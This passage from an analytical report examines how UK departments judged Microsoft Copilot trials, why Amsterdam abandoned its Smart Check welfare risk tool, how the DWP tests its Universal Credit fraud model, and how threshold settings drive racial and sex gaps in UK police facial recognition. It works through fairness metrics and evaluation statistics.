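| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users were much faster and more accurate on the summaries. On the spreadsheet they were slower and less accurate, although diarists had reported saving more than half an hour per data analysis. Time alone is a poor measure, because Copilot users finished the slide nearly eight minutes sooner, but it scored 1.5 for accuracy and would have needed correcting. Some of its errors may have come from their spreadsheet analysis, which the slide was based on.

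The evaluators concluded that the observed tasks showed trends similar to the diaries, which suggested that bias had little effect. That is generous, because two of the four tasks went against the diaries, and the spreadsheet task showed an effect in the opposite direction. But the sessions were too small to overturn the diaries. Three Copilot users and two colleagues did the summaries. If all five were equally fast, the three Copilot users would still all finish ahead of the other two one time in ten by chance. The department advised treating the results with caution.

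The observed sessions also left out the most common use of Copilot, transcribing or summarising meetings, because the researchers could not fit it into a session. It made up 16% of the diary entries. Nobody compared Copilot's meeting notes with a recording, so the only evidence of their quality is users' opinions.

The diary also asked about hallucinations, specifically whether people had ever met "false or misleading information presented as fact" while using Copilot. Of the 300, 22% said they had, 43% said they had not and 11% were unsure, while most of the rest did not answer. The 22% is a share of people over several weeks, so it can't be turned into an error rate per document. It also counts only the errors that people noticed, and a user who never checked anything would truthfully answer no. Interviewees who used Copilot lightly, for instance to improve the tone of an email they had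 already written, tended to report fewer problems.

A sampled evaluation of a few hundred summaries and drafts would have settled the matter fairly cheaply.

### The Department for Work and Pensions' comparison group

Unlike the first two evaluations, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (January 2026) compares Copilot users with colleagues who had no licence. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 with 3,549 head-office staff. In a survey, 1,716 users and 2,535 unlicensed colleagues reported how long eight routine tasks took them each day. The department then used regression to estimate the difference between the groups while holding other characteristics constant. The headline result is a saving of 19 minutes a day.

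The estimated time saving was only 10 to 12 minutes with no adjustment, or with adjustments for grade, age, job and similar characteristics. It rose to 19 minutes when the analysts also adjusted for interest in AI. They suggest that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of the time Copilot saves them. That is possible, and the analysts had committed to the model with all these adjustments before collecting any data.

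However, the survey asked about people's initial interest in Copilot after they had used it for months. People who had come to like it may have remembered being keen from the start, and adjusting for an answer that Copilot has influenced can distort the estimate in either direction. The unadjusted interval runs from 7 to 12 minutes and the final one from 17 to 22, so the choice of adjustments affected the estimate far more than chance did.

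The 19 minutes also can't be meaningfully compared with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial, because it is an average per task rather than a daily total. The department averaged the savings on eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for searching. Those savings add up to 155 minutes a day, about a third of a working day, yet only 30% of users in the same survey said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. Most people presumably don't do all eight tasks daily, which would explain some of the gap.

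The evaluations also differ on which tasks benefit. Using Copilot for scheduling took extra time in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries but saved 19 minutes a day in this evaluation. Summarising meetings gave one of the largest savings in the diaries but the smallest in this evaluation. No one scored the work itself, but users rated their own output about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than non-users rated theirs, and 85% thought Copilot's meeting notes were good or very good.

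### From the survey to the announcements

The government publicised the 26-minute saving in a press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, on the day the cross-government report came out. It said that the saving was equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back, every year. This figure appears to be 20,000 licence holders times 13 days, divided by a working year of 230 days. It therefore assumes that all licence holders saved the average reported by the 7,115 who answered the survey. If the others had saved nothing, the total would be equivalent to about 400 people. The true figure is presumably between the two, provided that the survey estimates are right.

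The release said that the time saved would go to "higher-value tasks". Many users reported this, but the trial had not been able to establish it. The release also cited the government's target of saving £45 billion through digital technology, without estimating how much of that Copilot might contribute. It quoted a work coach from the Department for Work and Pensions who was "involved in the trial" and had used Copilot to help a self-employed customer revive her small business. But according to that department's evaluation, frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres had no access during its trial. The coach may have used the free version, which all the department's staff got in April 2025.

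In a written statement the same day, recorded in UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), ministers said the experiment had used "a robust methodology". They acknowledged the 17% who noticed no clear saving, and promised a new AI adoption unit would take the findings forward.

The August report did not visibly change any of this. A month later, the Department for Business and Trade's evaluators summarised their findings in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025). They described the time savings and satisfaction scores but left out the finding on productivity, and said that work on value for money was still under way. Chivite-Matthews and colleagues had planned a cost-benefit analysis from the start, and without one the department could not say whether the licences were worth buying.

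Technology minister Kanishka Narayan promoted a different trial, in which government engineers reported saving 56 minutes a day with AI, and spoke of "a £45bn jackpot". In July 2026 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, was still telling departments to plan better if they wanted to secure the £45 billion (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*).

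The NHS has since bought Copilot on a much larger scale, also based on a self-reported figure. A government release, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, reported a saving of 43 minutes a day in a trial with more than 30,000 staff in 90 organisations. Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* noted that this was the participants' own estimate. NHS England repeated the figure in June 2026 when it announced Copilot for 505,000 staff by October (*500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*).

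Office Watch, a website about Microsoft's office software, has since reported that a Freedom of Information request traced the figure to 86 self-selected case studies in a report by a firm that sells Copilot roll-outs (*Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*). This second-hand account needs confirming. If it is right, the 30,000 is the number of people who had the tool, and hardly any of them supplied evidence.

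### How officials weigh results

Research on how policymakers read evaluations, though none of it concerns AI, helps to explain why a single number is repeated so widely. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), ran experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. They asked participants what effect they expected a development programme to have, showed them results from an evaluation, and asked again.

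In theory, a reader should move further towards a precise estimate than towards a vague one. If both the first guess and the evidence follow a bell curve, the weight the evidence deserves is:

weight = (uncertainty of the guess)² / [(uncertainty of the guess)² + (uncertainty of the evidence)²]

An official who expects Copilot to save 10 minutes a day, give or take 10, might read that it saves 26. If the new figure is accurate to within 2 minutes, it should get a weight of 0.96, and the official should expect a saving of about 25 minutes. If it is accurate only to within 20 minutes, it should get a weight of 0.2, and the official should expect about 13. Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers took too little account of this difference in precision, a bias they call variance neglect. Policymakers also changed their estimates more after results that beat their expectations than after disappointing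 ones.

Officials would have needed a range around the 26-minute estimate, even a rough one, that allowed for who replied and how accurately they guessed. A confidence interval would not have helped much. With 7,115 replies, it would have been less than a minute either way, but a large sample does not correct a biased measurement, as with Canada's 130,000 call reviews.

*RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, examines how well published results predict what a government will get. It covers nudges, which are small changes, such as a reworded letter or a reminder, meant to get more people to take up a service. In academic journals, nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials run by two US government "nudge units", covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points, which is still a gain but about a sixth of the published effect.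 About 70% of the gap came from journals publishing mainly the successful trials, a problem that small samples made worse.

The UK departments deserve credit for publishing partly unflattering results, which the journals had failed to do. But much the same selection can happen later, when a press office chooses which number to repeat.

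## Amsterdam's welfare application score: a shadow run, then a live pilot

While UK departments judged Copilot mainly by what its users said about it, Amsterdam judged Smart Check, a tool for screening welfare applications, by what investigators found when they checked the applications it flagged. The city did this first in a shadow run, when the tool's output affected nobody, and again in a live pilot in 2023. Smart Check passed its tests after the city corrected it for bias, but it then did badly on live applications and the city abandoned it.

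### Fifteen features and a threshold

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Payment may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city. He gave them to reporters for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint investigation by three newsrooms.

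Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first reading of each welfare application. It gave the application a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided details such as postcodes that can indicate ethnic origin.

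The city wanted to run fewer investigations and have a higher share of them end in a rejection. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' methods account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, takes these aims from the city's internal documents. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city cared more about preventing such debts than about catching as many fraudsters as possible.

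When the tool flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city described these steps in a public register of government algorithms (Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*). Income officers handled the applications that the tool had not flagged, and could still send one to the investigators.

### What the training data did to the threshold

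The developers trained Smart Check on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations to find which features went with faulty applications. Caseworkers had chosen those cases, so the data left out applicants they had not investigated. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled migrants more often than others, the tool could learn the same bias. The city also admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation.

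More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas in practice the old process flagged about 7% of people. This difference changes what a score means. If the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data, the true odds for an ordinary applicant would be:

true odds = odds from the score × [b / (1 − b)] / [t / (1 − t)]

Here b is the base rate among ordinary applicants and t is the rate in the training data. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. With t at 50% and b at 7%, the corrected odds are about 0.096 to 1, so an applicant who just crossed the threshold had roughly a 9% chance of needing investigation. The city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94 for it to mean a 56% chance. These numbers are rough because the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but they suggest that 0.56 was far too low.

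### The shadow run

The city ran the first version of the tool on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators then rechecked the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city's main fairness measure was the false positive share, the share of all applicants in a group whom the tool wrongly flagged.

By that measure, the tool was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Overall, the tool was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers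 it was meant to replace.

Rechecking only the flagged applications was enough to calculate the false positive share, but not to find out how many faulty applications the tool had missed. Investigators may also have been inclined to agree with the tool if they knew it had flagged every file they reviewed.

### Which group the tool treated worse

Lighthouse Reports published four rates each for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model. These are enough to calculate how many applicants in each group were rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly not flagged and wrongly not flagged. For example, 137 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged, and the false positive rate was 25.86%, so about 530 of the 1,000 did not need investigating.

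| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed investigation, flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Needed investigation, missed | 261 | 243 |
| Did not need it, flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Did not need it, not flagged | 393 | 226 |

From the same counts, an evaluator can argue that the tool was biased against either group.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
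| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share missed among those who needed investigation (false negative rate) | 55.6% | 40.8% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so the tool would seem too hard on Dutch applicants to an investigator who cared only about wasted visits. A higher false negative rate could help or hurt a group, because an applicant whose mistake goes unnoticed avoids an investigation but may end up in debt.

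The city chose the false positive share because needless investigations do harm, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of the tool's efficiency. The choice is defensible, but the false positive share divides wrong flags by all applicants, including those who did need investigating. If the tool had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

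The base rates in these figures are 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Rates that high fit the training data much better than a year of ordinary applications, so the published rates probably describe past investigations. The 30% gap that Lighthouse Reports attributes to the shadow run may also describe past investigations, since it matches the ratio of 17.7 to 13.7.

Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the reporters' knowledge. The reporters had to trust the city's numbers, though they saw no sign of tampering and the results largely agreed with internal reports. The city could not reproduce its split between training and test cases, and the figures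 for the corrected model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The totals also cover one characteristic at a time, so they don't show how the tool treated groups such as migrant women.

### Why the rates cannot all be equal

The formula below connects the base rate b with three of the error rates in the table:

false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR)

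FDR is the false discovery rate and FNR is the false negative rate. The formula follows from the share of all applicants who were correctly flagged, b(1 − FNR). Multiplying this share by FDR / (1 − FDR), the number of wrong flags for each correct one, gives the wrong flags as a share of all applicants. Dividing the result by 1 − b, the share who did not need investigating, gives the false positive rate.

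A tool's false positive rate depends on the base rate as well as on its false discovery and false negative rates. If two groups have different base rates, the three error rates cannot all be equal across the groups unless the tool predicts perfectly or never makes a correct flag. For example, if a third of flags were wrong in both of Amsterdam's groups and the tool missed half the faulty applications in each, the false positive rate would be 22% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones.

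An agency can often narrow several gaps together, although the formula rules out closing all of them at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates this limit when it writes that reducing the gap on one measure always increases it on another. If the city had cancelled one in five flags on non-Dutch applicants at random, the gap in the share flagged would have fallen from 18 points to 8, and the gap in false positive rates from 18 to 9. The false discovery rates would not have changed. The false negative rates would also have moved closer, because the tool would have missed another 71 faulty non-Dutch applications per 1,000 applicants.

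Cancelling flags by nationality would raise its own legal problem. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands' human rights institute, explains that Dutch law, with few exceptions, bars decision-makers from explicitly using a protected characteristic. A rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is also unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to reach it. Because judges weigh this case by case, Weerts treats fairness measures as a way to detect possible discrimination but says they can never replace the legal test.

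### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to fix the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. In a made-up example, 50 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants needed investigating. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, each group would have had 55. Counting each of the 50 Western cases 1.1 times and each of the 60 non-Western cases about 0.92 times brings both groups to 55. Among applicants who did not need investigating, Western ones count for less and non-Western ones for more. The city's weights went in these directions. Training on data weighted this way makes a model less likely to pick up features that merely signal nationality.

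After the change, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

In internal tests, the new version was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. Before the tool had affected any real cases, the city wrote in its public register that the tool judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

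Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants as a whole but leave it in place for smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. Such bias would be hard to detect because each added characteristic makes the groups in the sample smaller.

### The live pilot

Nearly 1,600 applications went through Smart Check during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the register gives April to July and openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives April to August.

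The number of investigations rose, although the city had wanted fewer. The share of flagged applications that did need investigating barely changed from the old process. The corrected tool wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. This reversed the tool's earlier bias and matched the direction of the caseworkers' own.

Smart Check may have been better at ranking applications than this suggests. Suppose caseworkers would have sent 110 of the 1,600 applications to investigators, 50 of them faulty, and the tool sent 160, 73 of them faulty. The hit rate is about the same, but with the tool, investigators find 23 more faulty applications and do 27 more needless investigations. The extra applications an agency investigates are usually less suspicious than the first ones, so keeping the hit rate steady while investigating more takes some skill. With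 a higher threshold, the tool might have had a better hit rate than the caseworkers on the same number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

Lighthouse Reports could not explain the new bias, and a higher threshold would not necessarily have removed it. The city had based the size of its correction on the gap in past data, so the correction may have been too strong for live applications if the gap among ordinary applicants was smaller. The applicants of summer 2023 may also have differed from earlier ones.

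Chance could also explain the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the tool wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. If the tool treated the sexes alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Under these assumptions, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

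The city's own evaluation was more favorable to the tool. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the tool appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The drop in false positives is hard to reconcile with the reporters' finding of more investigations at a similar hit rate. In the example of 110 and 160 investigations, the number of wrong flags would fall only if the hit rate rose from 45% to more than 62%. But one of the pilot's stated goals was to lower the proportion of false positives, and if the city meant that this proportion fell slightly, both accounts can be right.

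### What the pilot could not measure

Lighthouse Reports says the tool fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so nobody could compare its results with caseworkers' decisions on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article instead says a person reviewed each application while the tool scored it. The register supports Lighthouse Reports' account, because it describes staff checks that began after the tool had labelled an application.

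The city could still compare the pilot with the caseworkers' earlier record, but that does not replace a comparison group. It could have created one by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers and having the same investigators judge both halves, without knowing whether a caseworker or the AI tool had flagged each application.

Missed cases were also hard to count in the live pilot. In the shadow run, the city could have checked a sample of unflagged applications without harming anyone. In the pilot, a faulty application that the tool didn't flag was discovered only if an income officer sent it to investigators anyway. The pilot data include some missed cases, presumably found this way, but the true number was probably higher.

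Investigating a random sample of unflagged applicants would have produced an estimate of how many unflagged applications were faulty. If 3% were, a sample of 200 would turn up about six and put about 194 people through a needless investigation. Even so, Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, advice from November 2023 on re-examining welfare payments, recommends combining risk profiling with random samples. Without random samples, an agency finds faults only where it already looks and trains its next model on the result.

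### The decision to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He had required the city to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and it could not. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

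No pilot could have met that condition, because a sample can only show that a gap is probably smaller than some amount. The city needed to decide beforehand how large a gap it would accept, just as Westminster City Council set a pass mark for its assistant's answers. It could also have compared any remaining gap with the one in caseworkers' decisions.

Some of the staff wanted to continue, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, suggested about 12 more months of testing and refining. If the 1,600 applications came in over three months, another 12 months would have brought about 6,400 more, the number needed to detect the gap between women and men in the example above. But every change to the model would have restarted the count, and the tool would have kept sending people to investigators.

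Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the tool, objected that stopping meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased. He called stopping "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

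The city first presented the plan to the Participation Council, the welfare clients' advisory body, in late 2021. The council's criticism led the developers to cut the number of variables and drop age, but in March 2022 the council advised ending the experiment altogether. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. Better test results would not have answered this objection. The 3% figure is plausible. If investigators look at 7% of applicants and find nothing wrong in more than half of them, they find a fault in less than 3.5% of all applicants.

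Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, told the reporters that it had always considered the existing system discriminatory too. She opposed the tool without defending the caseworkers, so Berkers's objection does not answer hers. De Zwart, who advised the city in November 2023 to end the project, suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

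Bodaar, who had helped to develop Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again.

### The UK's random comparison group

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar tool on a much larger scale and has kept it running. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. The DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. A model scores each request for fraud risk, and an employee reviews the high-risk ones before payment.

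The DWP mixes a random selection of requests with those the model has flagged. The employees who decide see no risk score and are not told whether the model flagged a request, so they cannot defer to it. In Amsterdam, investigators knew about the flag, and the city relied on training and work instructions to prevent automation bias. The random requests also show what checks would find without a model, so the DWP can keep measuring the model's advantage without stopping the service.

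The department puts that advantage at "around 3 times", meaning that staff found fraud about three times as often in flagged requests as in randomly sampled ones. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published in December 2025, explains that the figure compares staff decisions on flagged requests with their decisions on a stratified random sample, which is drawn separately within subgroups.

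Finding fraud three times as often in flagged requests as in random ones does not show how many flags are wrong. If staff find fraud in 2% of random requests, they find it in 6% of flagged ones, and 94% of the flags are wrong. If the random rate is 20%, only 40% of the flags are wrong. The DWP has not published either rate. It estimates fraud and error in advances at between nothing and £60 million, or at most 7.5% of the money paid. If the random sample had a similar rate, at least 77% of flags would be wrong, though this is only a rough guide because the estimate covers only advances that got past the department's checks.

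The DWP also withholds the number of requests checked, so nobody outside the department can calculate a confidence interval. If staff had found 20 frauds in 1,000 random requests and 60 in 1,000 flagged ones, the flagged requests would have three times the fraud rate, with a confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.9 times.

Beating random selection is also easier than beating experienced staff. If 3% of Amsterdam's applications were faulty and investigators found a fault in 40% of those that Smart Check flagged, a flagged application was about 13 times as likely to be faulty as a randomly selected one. The tool still failed because the city compared it with caseworkers, who did about equally well.

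### What the DWP tested for bias

An earlier fairness analysis by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), from February 2024, found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It became public only when the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request (Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the DWP had "not yet done enough" to understand the impact of machine learning, and the DWP promised to publish its analysis (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

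DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by the share of requests that the model flagged and by the share of those flags that staff confirmed as fraud. It divides each group's share by the largest group's, and the DWP calls the ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25. If a group's two ratios are both high or both low, the DWP takes this as a sign that the model is following real differences in fraud.

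That rule can approve a model that wrongly flags one group much more often than another. Suppose the model flagged 2% of one group's requests and 6% of another's, and staff confirmed 30% of the first group's flags and 32% of the second's. Both rates would be higher for the second group, but the model would have wrongly flagged 1.4% of the first group's requests and 4.1% of the second's.

The results were mixed:

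- For couples and people who reported an illness, both shares moved in the same direction, which the department counted as a good result.
- The model flagged people aged 16 to 34 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and its flags on them were more often right.
- It also flagged some other age groups more often, but those flags were less often right.
- It flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and staff rejected the flagged requests at an equivalent rate.

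Whether the model was unfair to non-UK nationals depends on the measure. Its false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was the same for them as for UK nationals, so by that measure it treated the two groups alike. But because it flagged non-UK nationals more often, it wrongly flagged a larger share of non-UK applicants than of UK applicants, which is bias by Amsterdam's standard. The assessment is also inconsistent, describing the rejection rates as equivalent in its results section but referring in its conclusion to a "reduced likelihood" that flags on non-UK nationals were correct.

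The DWP could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, which it calculates from the date of birth. It tests the others only if at least 70% of claimants have answered its optional equality questions, and too few of those the model flagged had done so. It therefore had no results for race, sex or disability as the law defines it. This is a serious gap, because the department can't infer from its results for age and nationality how the model treats other groups.

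The department nevertheless concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept using the model while retraining it. It argued partly that a wrong flag does little harm. When staff approve a flagged request, the payment arrives a median of one day later than an automatically approved one, and the main benefit claim isn't affected. That is far milder than a home visit in Amsterdam and a fair reason to tolerate more wrong flags. But up to half of these applicants were delayed by more than a day, and people ask for an advance because they need money quickly.

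The National Audit Office has covered the DWP's use of machine learning in its reports on the department's accounts. One report described a model trained on past claims and fraud referrals, with a manual review of each flagged claim and a weekly fairness analysis, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, written when the department had not yet published any results, noted that the auditors had also warned that such tools could lead to discriminatory outcomes.

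The model's financial return looks small, at most about £1.6 million a year according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The department did not disclose the model's cost, but argued that its wider improvements in fraud control had indirectly prevented much larger losses.

In August 2026, the IMA, the UK body that monitors the rights of EU citizens, closed an inquiry into whether the DWP's model disadvantaged certain nationalities. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that IMA staff saw classified DWP information and were assured that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. It also cites the department's other safeguards. However, leaving nationality out does not prevent unequal results. Amsterdam also left it out, and the first version of Smart Check was still almost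 twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality.

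## Facial recognition searches by UK police

UK police leaders learned in 2024 that the software forces use to search custody photographs wrongly suggests Black and Asian people as matches far more often than white people. Forces were still using it in November 2026, whereas Amsterdam gave up its welfare tool because the city could not rule out discrimination. How often the software makes these errors depends on a single setting, which police leaders raised in late 2024 and soon lowered again.

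### Two kinds of search and one setting

In a retrospective facial recognition search, a trained operator uses software to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a dashcam or a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Police forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

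In live facial recognition, cameras on a van or lamppost scan the faces of passers-by. Software compares every face with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers when it finds a match. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has about 17,000 people on its watchlist, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*.

In both kinds of search, the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and staff see only the pairs that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false matches, because strangers rarely score very high. It also removes true matches, because a blurred or outdated picture of the right person can score lower than a sharp picture of a lookalike. Each product has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.9 on one is not equivalent to 0.9 on another.

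### The laboratory test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the database's software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). The testers mixed one custody-style photograph of each volunteer with about 180,000 real custody images, divided equally between Black, Asian and white men and women.

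They then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs they had left out. Because they knew who everyone was, they did not need an expert to judge which results were correct. The false positive rate here is the share of searches for people not in the database that still returned a match.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Right person missed |
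|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 8.1% |

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Most of its errors therefore come from searches for people who are not in the database.

The Home Office says the software found the right person in "over 99%" of searches at the setting the police use. Neither the department nor the police would disclose that setting, but based on the laboratory's figures, it must be about 0.80 or lower, with a false positive rate of at least 2.7%. The Home Office's summary omits both the setting and the false positive rate, and says the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

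According to the laboratory's report, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. The errors were concentrated in certain combinations of ethnicity and sex.

| | False positives at 0.85 | At 0.80 | At 0.75 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 90.1% |
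| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 99.0% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 90.5% |

Press reports said that the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The rates were 9.9% and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80. Because the rate for white women is so close to zero, a small change in it would change the ratio a lot. The ratio falls to 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and to 5 at 0.70, but the gap between the two rates widens from 10 to 57 percentage points over the same range, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that the software is fairer at lower thresholds.

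The 9.9% rate is uncertain because it comes from only 60 Black women, each of whom appeared in about ten searches. A woman whose face resembles a stranger's in one photograph will probably resemble it in the next, so her searches are not independent. The laboratory's standard error of 2.6 points allows for this and gives an interval of roughly 5% to 15%, about as precise as 130 independent searches would have been. The difference between Black and white women is still far too large to be due to chance.

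Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives, and with them the inequality in false matches, but the software then missed some groups more often than others. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

### Who ends up on the list

A false match in a retrospective search harms a person whose custody photograph is in the database, and who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory therefore also calculated which people the software would wrongly suggest if the people police searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people they arrest. The table uses a threshold of 0.70 and the top suggestion from each search. The first column is calculated from the arrest numbers in the laboratory's report.

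| | Share of searches | Share of wrong top suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

Black and Asian people would account for about 18% of the searches but 56% of the wrong suggestions. If police searched for all six groups equally often, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong suggestions instead of 9%. The laboratory concluded that who the police search for can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm.

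These rates may not hold in police work. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none came from CCTV. The laboratory warned that the police might have to adjust the threshold because image quality affects the scores.

The real database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives every search more chances to find a lookalike. If each extra image added the same small, independent chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2% would become about 19%. The real database presumably holds many more white men than any other group, so the gaps between groups could be wider or narrower in practice. The laboratory did not test whether operators and investigators reject incorrect matches.

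### Raising the threshold, and lowering it again

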